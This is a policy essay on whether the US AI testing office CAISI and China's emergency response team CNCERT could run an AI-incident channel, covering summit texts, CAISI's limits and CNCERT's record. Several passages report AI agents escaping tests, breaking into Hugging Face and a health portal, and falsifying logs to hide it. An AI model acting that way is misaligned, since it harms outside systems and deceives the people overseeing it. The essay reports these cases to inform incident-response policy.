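# Whether the US and China Can Coordinate on AI Risks Through CAISI and CNCERT

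## What the two governments have agreed, and the idea of working through institutes

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence and to open a communication line for AI incidents. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm because it malfunctioned, someone misused or stole it, or it did something its makers did not expect. The two governments have not published their own definition or said who will answer the line.

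The two governments could coordinate through a pair of technical bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models, and CNCERT/CC (CNCERT), China's national computer network emergency response body. Neither government has publicly chosen this pairing. Whether it could work depends on what the two bodies are able to do and whether the two rival governments would maintain the arrangement once relations worsened. The diplomatic record is short and gives some reason for doubt on both points.

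### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, traced the idea of an emergency line for AI to a 2023 meeting in Woodside, California, where President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister appeared to seriously want one. The two governments then held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

Foreign-policy officials led both delegations. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American one, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, with support from several other agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet, data and AI regulator, which supervises CNCERT. Geopolitechs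 interpreted the line-up as a sign that Washington wanted a specialised channel on AI risk, while Beijing wanted another dialogue that would help steady the relationship, much as climate talks once had.

Both governments publicly called the talks "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Talks open window for cooperation*), but they issued no joint statement and started no project. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that, in private, the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and steered the conversation to US export controls. The four are anonymous, and their account seems to reflect the American side's view. But Beijing explicitly objected to American restrictions in its own public account, which supports them on that point. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, later attributed the difficulty to a general suspicion among Chinese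 officials, who he said see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

Engineers might have got a little further than the diplomats did. But if Chinese officials believed that the Americans were using safety to hold China back, they would have been just as suspicious of engineers.

Sullivan and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, later agreed on a second round, as Geopolitechs reported in *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but the Biden administration left office without holding it. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them not particularly interested.

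In 2024 the two governments agreed on one sentence. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed, in the White House's words, the need to "maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". This is narrower than an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times described it. Command and control also includes the sensors that detect a launch and the software that sorts their signals, and a government could automate much of this and still leave the decision to fire with a person. The sentence was also easy to agree to, because neither side much wanted to hand that decision to a machine. Sullivan valued it mainly as a precedent, a "breaking of the seal".

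### Three summits in 2026

The Trump administration became willing to discuss AI with China in the spring of 2026 because the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed officials in both capitals. Trump went to Beijing in mid-May, and on 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to talk of guardrails between competitors, but that he wanted some anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

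In July Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Bessent would lead the US delegation in September at the first official US-China talks on AI under Trump. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and afterwards told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI", as Sedensky (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

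Several times in 2026, Bessent gave details in spoken remarks, while the Chinese government's written statements kept to general terms. The written texts are therefore a better guide to what China has accepted.

Xi came to the White House on 24 September. Before they met, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. Xi seemed not to agree entirely. The Los Angeles Times, in *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026), reported that he called on the two countries to ensure that AI development is "always under human control".

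### The September texts side by side

The visit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis*. Instead, each government published its own list of results. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, Washington time, and Tulsa Today reprinted it as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) on 26 September. The two lists are nearly identical on AI, differing in one noun and one preposition.

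| Point | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
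| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | No such item; "AI" throughout |
| Military crisis communication | No item in the reprinted text | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" |

The term "super intelligence" mostly reflects Trump's taste. American officials use it to mean "artificial intelligence", so the AI Dialogue and the SI Dialogue are the same talks. However, the term also has an older meaning, a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, and by that definition a channel for "SI incidents" would have had nothing to report so far. Neither government seems to intend this. But whoever defines an incident will have to decide which systems it covers, and the two governments' lists use different terms. Oddly, the Americans recorded an agreement on terminology that the Chinese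 ignored the same day, which suggests some caution about any understanding that only one side has written down.

Both lists also have more serious gaps. Neither defines an incident, names an agency or sets a date for opening the channel. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that the real questions were whether the text defined an incident and "who sits at each end", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

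### Shenzhen and human control of military AI

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", besides having a direct channel for serious incidents, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September lists contain nothing so specific. In the same speech, he warned that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

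Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside that year's APEC summit. According to the Chinese account in the state newspaper Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. He had used much the same words in Washington. The Chinese readout also included a pledge to cooperate more on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A day after the meeting, the American government had not yet published its own readout.

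Then, on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed, more specifically, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government broadcaster Voice of America, noted that this agreement was in no written statement from the talks, so the claim depends on Bessent's account. China's published words are compatible with it, since keeping AI under human control everywhere would include the military, but they do not confirm it.

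Bessent's own wording also varies. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him speaking at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "no major military operation" starting without a human being involved. A drone that picks its own target in battle would break a rule about any military decision, but it might well comply with a rule about major operations if a general had ordered the battle. "Involved" could also mean anything from choosing the target to pressing a button when the software recommends it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits on which decisions are reserved for humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine advises.

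The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima sentence but weaker in form. The Lima sentence covered one kind of decision, and the White House put it in writing. TechRadar observed in *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

### Where things stood in early December 2026

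VOA (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported days before the leaders met in Shenzhen that the incident channel was not yet operational, although Bessent and He had discussed it in September. Communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

The summit does not seem to have changed this. In early December The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the AI Dialogue and the channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting about AI in Shenzhen. Under both September lists, another exchange was due by the end of November. The presidents did talk about AI, and one or both governments may count that as the exchange, but there is no public sign that officials worked on the details.

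Another occasion is coming up at the G20 summit in Miami, which the Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty dated to 14 and 15 December in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, but his quoted remarks did not mention AI.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows, VOA reported in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Events in the two months after the summit do not contradict him. But two months is a short time for two large bureaucracies to build a channel, and an unfinished one in December is weak evidence that there will never be one.

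### Some basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the highest yet reached. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, often before its release. Testers evaluating hacking ability, for instance, might give the model access to a mock company network with known weaknesses and record how far it gets, how often, and with how much help. The result depends heavily on the set-up, which is one reason two governments might want to compare methods.

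AI safety institutes are government bodies whose staff run such evaluations and work on better ones. Britain and the United States announced the first two in late 2023, and CAISI is the American institute under a new name. Computer emergency response teams, or CERTs, are much older. The US government funded the first at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled a good part of the early internet. CERTs take in reports of security incidents, work out what happened, warn others who may be exposed and exchange technical details with teams abroad. Pairing CAISI with CNCERT would therefore join an office that mainly runs tests with one that comes from a tradition of incident response.

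A confidence-building measure is a modest step, such as giving notice of a military exercise, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side builds. Arms control limits what the parties may build, hold or do. The September agreement consists entirely of confidence-building measures, and McGuire described the value of dialogue in those terms. Trump had ruled out limits before Xi reached the White House. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

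Arms control usually relies on verification, which means gathering evidence of whether the other side is keeping a commitment. A warning channel can work with much less verification, but a government that receives no message cannot tell whether nothing happened or its counterpart chose to stay silent.

### The institute model

Under the institute model, each government assigns one technical body to test frontier models and collect incident reports at home, and lets that body speak to its counterpart abroad under political direction. The technical staff establish facts and pass messages, while ministers or their deputies decide what the staff may disclose and how the country responds.

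No official text describes such an arrangement. Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggested something close to it. He told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions or new regulators. Before that, he said, each government would need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the endorsement of leaders yields "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through.

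Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, escapes from an American company's test and gets into a Chinese hospital's network. China would see an intrusion from American machines and would have to guess whether it was an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not. Agents have already broken into outside systems. In 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

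Currently, Bessent's office would have to contact He's office, and neither would have the technical facts readily available. Under the institute model, the company would report to CAISI, whose staff would find out which model was involved, what instructions it had and whether it was still running. A political official would then approve a message to CNCERT, which would compare it with what the hospital's engineers could see and report to its superiors. The Chinese leadership would have CNCERT's assessment rather than only an American politician's word, but would still have to decide whether to believe CAISI.

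Passing messages through the institutes would slow them down. In the gravest cases, that delay could rule the institutes out as the main channel. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that communication about an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders. The institute channel would have to be secondary to a line between leaders, and someone would need to decide in advance which incidents bypass the institutes.

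Political direction is also awkward. Bessent and He are responsible for the AI talks, but CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, not Bessent's Treasury, and CNCERT's parent, the CAC, had only a supporting part in Geneva. Neither CAISI nor CNCERT has visibly led any part of the talks. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times before the September summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it. By that standard, even a capable institute would fall short if ministers ignored it. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), he interpreted the summit's emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make stability between the two countries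 more durable than their presidents' friendship.

The two institutes could pass on warnings, compare test methods and support verification, but political backing for these jobs is uneven. Passing on warnings has the most, because both September lists provide for a channel. Comparing test methods rests on Bessent's word, with no published Chinese commitment, although at least one Chinese expert has proposed much the same. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes the expert as calling a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommending narrower work, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. The institutes have no mandate to support verification. They might one day help to check a commitment, for instance by working out what evidence would show that a developer had run the tests it promised, but the two governments have made no commitment of that sort.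 The closest is Bessent's account of human control over military operations, and neither army is likely to let a civilian testing office inspect its command systems.

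## Choosing the American body: what CAISI can and cannot do

CAISI is the natural American candidate. The Asia Society calls it the US government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models, and the leading American developers already let its staff test their models. But it is a small office with no permanent director, and it cannot require companies to do anything.

### From safety institute to CAISI

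The Biden administration put CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Companies mostly adopt NIST's standards by choice, and the institute also relied on their goodwill. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart, according to a wiki page, the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceX's AI business) have since made similar arrangements, bringing the total to five companies.

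The second Trump administration disliked the institute's name more than its work. It left the institute out of an AI summit in Paris in early 2025. But an early draft of the press release on the renaming listed largely the same duties, including contact with other countries, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The name changed again before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security for too long, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.

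In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is the same office, and CAISI remains the easier name to use.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives CAISI's official mission. CAISI is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial models. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It also assesses "adversary" systems, including China's, looking for backdoors and foreign influence, and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The mission does not include warning foreign governments of accidents.

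CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The EA Crux Project gives the same figure for the institute's initial budget, so its funding does not seem to have grown, although the models have become far more capable. At about $250,000 per employee, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Keeping even a modest incident desk staffed day and night would take about five of those 40. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that Commerce sponsor a new laboratory, on the grounds that no existing federal institution has the necessary scale and technical depth.

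### How a pre-release evaluation works

An evaluation starts when the developer gives evaluators access to an unreleased model, under terms that protect the developer's trade secrets. To measure the model's capabilities, evaluators will prefer a version without the usual safeguards. If a model refuses to answer a question about nerve gas, they learn little about whether it could answer correctly.

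The evaluators then decide what to look for. CAISI concentrates on hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons. Testers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains.

Building a single test can take a lot of work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. Experts chose its 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions concern chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses, and Scale keeps them private so that the answers don't end up in models' training data. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. More worryingly, models usually answered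 questions even when they identified them as potentially dangerous.

Testing agents is harder. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods would check only whether it booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake along the way. To find such a mistake, evaluators have to review everything the agent did. This skill would be very useful for an incident channel, because working out what an agent did in a test is much like working out what it did inside a Chinese hospital's network.

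Finally, the evaluators report what they found. The developer may fix problems and have the model tested again before deciding whether to release it. The public may never see the report. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR it was very difficult to make the results informative outside the settings of the test. CAISI could therefore tell CNCERT what a model had done under particular conditions, but could seldom promise how it would behave in a real network.

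### Voluntary access

CAISI issues no licences and cannot block or delay a release. It can recommend changes, but developers can ignore them. If a developer refuses access, CAISI cannot compel it. CAISI would have no more power after an accident. A company that lost control of an agent might well call its lawyers before calling CAISI, and its voluntary testing agreement may not require it to call CAISI at all.

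In September 2026 the administration gave the companies another voluntary arrangement. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord promising, among other things, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would hire auditors by the end of the year and aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press report what role was left for government testing if companies hired their own evaluators.

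One reason to choose CAISI is that, unlike a private auditor, it can speak for the United States, at least in principle, and China would presumably want to hear from a government. But the auditors may come to know more about the models than CAISI does. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, and neither is among the five companies that the Asia Society listed in the summer as having agreements with CAISI.

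### Leadership and publications in 2026

In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. The Asia Society attributes this to his earlier work as a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Commerce replaced him with Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July, after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) noted that nobody had given a reason. In November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

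Administration officials also reportedly told CAISI in June to pause publication of its evaluation reports while they carried out a new executive order. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The pause was at best partial, although the Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists assessments of two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August, some joint work with the British institute, and guidance, published under CAISI's newest name, on preparing for incidents during training and testing. If the pause now mainly covers American models, Beijing could fairly complain that CAISI publicises the weaknesses of Chinese models but not those of American ones.

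The biggest change since the summer is who directs CAISI's staff. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

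Critics fear that the White House will soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. This closeness could both help and hurt CAISI as a channel to China. A warning would more quickly reach the people who can approve it, but Chinese officials would have more reason to wonder whether engineers or political staff had written it.

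### The executive order of 2 June

Trump's order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a second system for testing models, led by agencies other than CAISI. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set it up. The NSA is the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency. CISA defends civilian government networks and helps protect critical infrastructure.

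The three agencies had to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and set a threshold on them. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is above the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government up to 30 days with the model before it goes to "trusted partners", selected early users such as operators of critical infrastructure. The general public may get the model much later than the partners do, although press reports often describe the period as 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing system.

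The order does not mention CAISI. It lists the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, among the officials to consult on the system's design, but not among those the NSA's director must consult before designating a model. CAISI may do more in practice than the order requires, since the Asia Society describes the security agencies as leading the tests "in coordination with CAISI", and CNA also reports that CAISI has a role. CAISI's mission covers only unclassified evaluations.

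Little else about the system is public. The administration had finished its framework by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies for the details. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson responding that officials would not broadcast things to everyone just because they were unclassified. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the National Cyber Director's office still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

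The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider can catch errors. It proposes that independent, government-funded research centres assess the tests, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The secrecy also makes coordination with China harder. Suppose the two governments agreed to warn each other about serious incidents involving the most capable models. The US would naturally define these as "covered frontier models", but CAISI could not tell CNCERT where the threshold was, and perhaps not even which models were above it. The two bodies would need a separate, unclassified definition.

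### Expertise and authority

The Asia Society argues that in both countries the people who best understand how to test frontier models have little power, while the agencies with power lack the specialised skill to test them. It says this gap will hold back the dialogue. It divides the work into technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political authorisation, and finds that no American agency does all five.

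The argument fits CAISI well. It also fits the Office of the National Cyber Director, which has tried to take the lead on frontier models although its main job is coordinating cyber defence. It fits the NSA less well, because the Asia Society itself credits the NSA with significant AI expertise. On hacking, the danger that both governments worry about most, the NSA has both the skill and the authority to designate models. Its weakness is breadth, since it has less reason to know how a model behaves in a hospital or a chemistry laboratory.

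The argument also overstates American authority. The NSA's director can designate a model but cannot stop its release. The strongest power the government used on a model in 2026 was export control, when Commerce barred "foreign nationals" from using Anthropic's Fable 5. CAISI's experts and the officials who control exports both work in Commerce, so the main problem in that case was that no rule connected them.

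The Asia Society's claim that the Geneva talks ended primarily because they were staffed by generalists is also debatable. According to Sullivan, the incoming administration was not much interested in continuing them, and it would probably have dropped talks staffed by engineers as well. Expertise matters more once both governments want to talk, as they now seem to.

Trump has since tried to bring the pieces together. In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force has 120 days, until early 2027, to make recommendations, and its work covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to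 match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force gives the government a place to settle arguments between agencies, but it doesn't give CAISI any more testers.

### CAISI and the other agencies

Four other agencies could staff all or part of the American side. The last column of the table is inferred from each agency's other work.

| Agency | Expertise on frontier models | Authority | Access to developers | Likely reception in Beijing |
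|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Broad, but few staff | None over companies | Voluntary agreements with five | Civilian, but it assesses Chinese models as an adversary's |
| State Department | Little | Can negotiate with foreign governments | Little | A familiar counterpart |
| CISA | Cyber defence | Can give orders to civilian federal agencies on their networks | Some, through the June order | Suspicious, given disputes over Chinese hacking |
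| NSA | Strong on hacking | Designates covered models | Up to 30 days, voluntary | Very poor: a spy agency |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Strong on nuclear and radiological risks | Little over AI companies | Classified work with Anthropic since 2024 | Wary: it looks after American warheads |

CISA's daily work is the closest match to CNCERT's, because both handle attacks on computer networks. If the two governments wanted only to exchange technical details of intrusions, CISA might be a better partner than CAISI. But choosing CISA would centre the relationship on Chinese hacking of American infrastructure, which the Asia Society considers especially sensitive. CISA also lacks CAISI's record of testing how frontier models behave.

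The NSA has the strongest domestic claim to represent the United States, but it is the hardest choice to justify abroad because its director also commands the military's hackers. The Asia Society expects the NSA to insist on a major role in assessing models, but does not think it a logical participant in the first talks with China. Yet the NSA often speaks for the government on these questions. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reported that when American AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director issued the public assessment on 2 December. NIST, which writes the government's cryptographic standards, was not among them.

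The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Since April 2024, the NNSA and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether the models could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. The NNSA has also developed software with Anthropic that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and other companies are learning the method through an industry group. The Asia Society thinks weapons of mass destruction may be the most workable early subject for technical exchange, since neither government wants third parties to acquire them. The NNSA would be hard to leave out of such talks, but it would be an odd choice to answer a call about a runaway AI agent.

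That leaves the State Department, which has diplomats but lacks the engineers. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, suggest that the department lead the American side with technical support from CAISI. They envision an office like the department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with a State Department director and a deputy from CAISI. They prefer civilian agencies because China has tended to disrupt military contacts when relations worsen.

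This division of labour seems better than having CAISI run the channel alone. CAISI has little diplomatic experience with China, and the Asia Society notes that American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety researchers. The main difficulty is that Bessent, not the State Department, leads the AI talks, and he may not want to hand over the channel.

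### What CAISI would need

CAISI would need a written mandate to receive incident reports from developers, assess them and discuss them with CNCERT. It has made a small start. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) explains that the administration's AI Action Plan gave NIST, including CAISI, the job of adding AI to incident-response standards. But CAISI could write those standards without hearing about any particular accident. The Super Intelligence Force has now told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If those reports go to Clayton's staff and they don't share them with CAISI, it will have nothing to discuss with CNCERT.

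It would also need rules on what it may share. For the agent in the Chinese hospital, CNCERT would want to know when the agent got out, which internet addresses it used, what it was trying to do and how to shut it down. CNCERT would not need the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), the company's full test instructions or details of unrelated software flaws the agent had found. Some facts are harder to sort, such as the method the agent used to break in, which would help the hospital repair its system but which China's hackers could use elsewhere.

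Developers would have to accept these rules as well. CAISI depends on their cooperation, and a company that feared its secrets might end up in Beijing could tell CAISI less. The safest arrangement would be to agree with each company beforehand on a short list of facts that CAISI may pass on in an emergency, and to ask its permission for anything else. Government lawyers would also have to decide in advance whether export controls apply to the technical details, because waiting for a licence would delay sharing them while an agent is loose.

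Lastly, CAISI would need to know which official can approve a message, and who can do so when that official is asleep or on a plane. At present its staff might turn to Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross, Clayton or Bessent. Clayton is a poor choice, even though he leads the Force, because a warning cleared by the head of American intelligence would lose much of the benefit of coming from a civilian office. Bessent or a senior State Department official would be better. Karson and Koh's deputy could give that official the technical facts directly, provided that CAISI, which lost two directors between April and July, can keep someone in the post.

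## Choosing the Chinese body: CNCERT and the alternatives

CNCERT already has a desk that takes reports of security incidents at any hour, with staff who are used to passing them on. CAISI would need to build one. But CNCERT has published little testing of frontier models, which is CAISI's main work. Other Chinese bodies know more about the models or are closer to the leadership, but none of them handles incident reports every day as CNCERT does.

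### An emergency team with state duties

CNCERT dates from August 2001. CNCERT/CC's English-language profile, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China*, describes it as a "non-governmental non-profit cybersecurity technical center" that coordinates emergency response across the country. The label "non-governmental" is at most formally accurate. In 2009 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which then oversaw CNCERT, issued rules on sharing internet security information in the telecoms industry. MIIT's *互联网网络安全信息通报实施办法* (2009) entrusted CNCERT with collecting, analysing and publishing this information, and required telecoms carriers, domain-name registrars and others to supply it. A government reorganisation in 2018 moved CNCERT from MIIT to the CAC. American officials would be wise to assume that any message from CNCERT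 has the CAC's approval.

CNCERT runs a platform that monitors important networks, such as those of banks, factories and mobile operators, for attacks. It also takes reports from users and from partner teams in China and abroad. It uses the monitoring data and these reports to produce alerts and advice. It has a presence in all 31 provinces and equivalent regions of the mainland, and runs the China National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of security flaws in software and equipment.

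The profile describes how CNCERT handles incident reports. People can send them by website, email, fax or telephone, and there is an English-language number. If CNCERT accepts a case and the evidence shows that the incident happened, its staff work with internet providers, registrars and security companies to stop it. CNCERT tells the sender what it did or why it turned the case down. It gives priority to incidents that affect critical infrastructure and to those reported by other countries' national response teams.

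Under its procedure, CNCERT would reply to an American warning, but it might not follow that procedure if the warning were politically awkward. Even a bare acknowledgement would be useful, because a government that hears nothing back cannot tell whether anyone has read its warning.

CNCERT certainly has practice handling security incidents. In 2014 it accepted 56,180 complaints and handled all but 108 of them, according to slides that Zhu, a staff member, presented to an internet conference. It also took down 744 large botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. By 2022 the yearly total had passed 100,000, according to China Daily's *CNCERT network security incident disposal cooperation* (2022). These are CNCERT's own figures, and presumably most of the incidents were routine, such as phishing emails and defaced websites. The figures are good evidence that CNCERT can sort and forward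 a great many reports, but much weaker evidence that its engineers would understand a runaway AI agent.

A better test came in May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware, which locked people's files and demanded payment, spread around the world within hours. Slides by Zhao (2018) give CNCERT's timeline. On 13 May it published an announcement and brought in two Chinese security companies, Antiy and 360, to analyse samples. By 3 p.m. the next day it had released response manuals for organisations, and the slides describe the spread as under control. This is CNCERT's assessment of its own work, and many other people around the world were fighting WannaCry at the same time. But responding to an AI agent loose in a hospital network would require much the same steps: get a sample, find someone who can analyse it, and tell everyone else what to block.

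CNCERT also has many foreign contacts. It had partnerships with 144 organisations in 63 countries or regions in 2014 and with 275 in 82 by 2022, and had signed memorandums with 33 of them. It belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a worldwide association, and helped to found APCERT, the equivalent for Asia and the Pacific. Its American connection is thin. According to Zhao's slides, 23 teams were using APCERT's platform for exchanging data on threats, such as lists of infected machines and malicious web addresses, while US-CERT, which is now part of CISA, received material through a mailing list as a "liaison partner". Still, this means that American and Chinese response teams have exchanged technical data without first needing a summit between their presidents.

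### CNCERT's part in AI policy

CNCERT came into AI policy through the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the risks of AI and recommends ways to deal with them. TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, published the framework. TC260 and CNCERT both work under the CAC.

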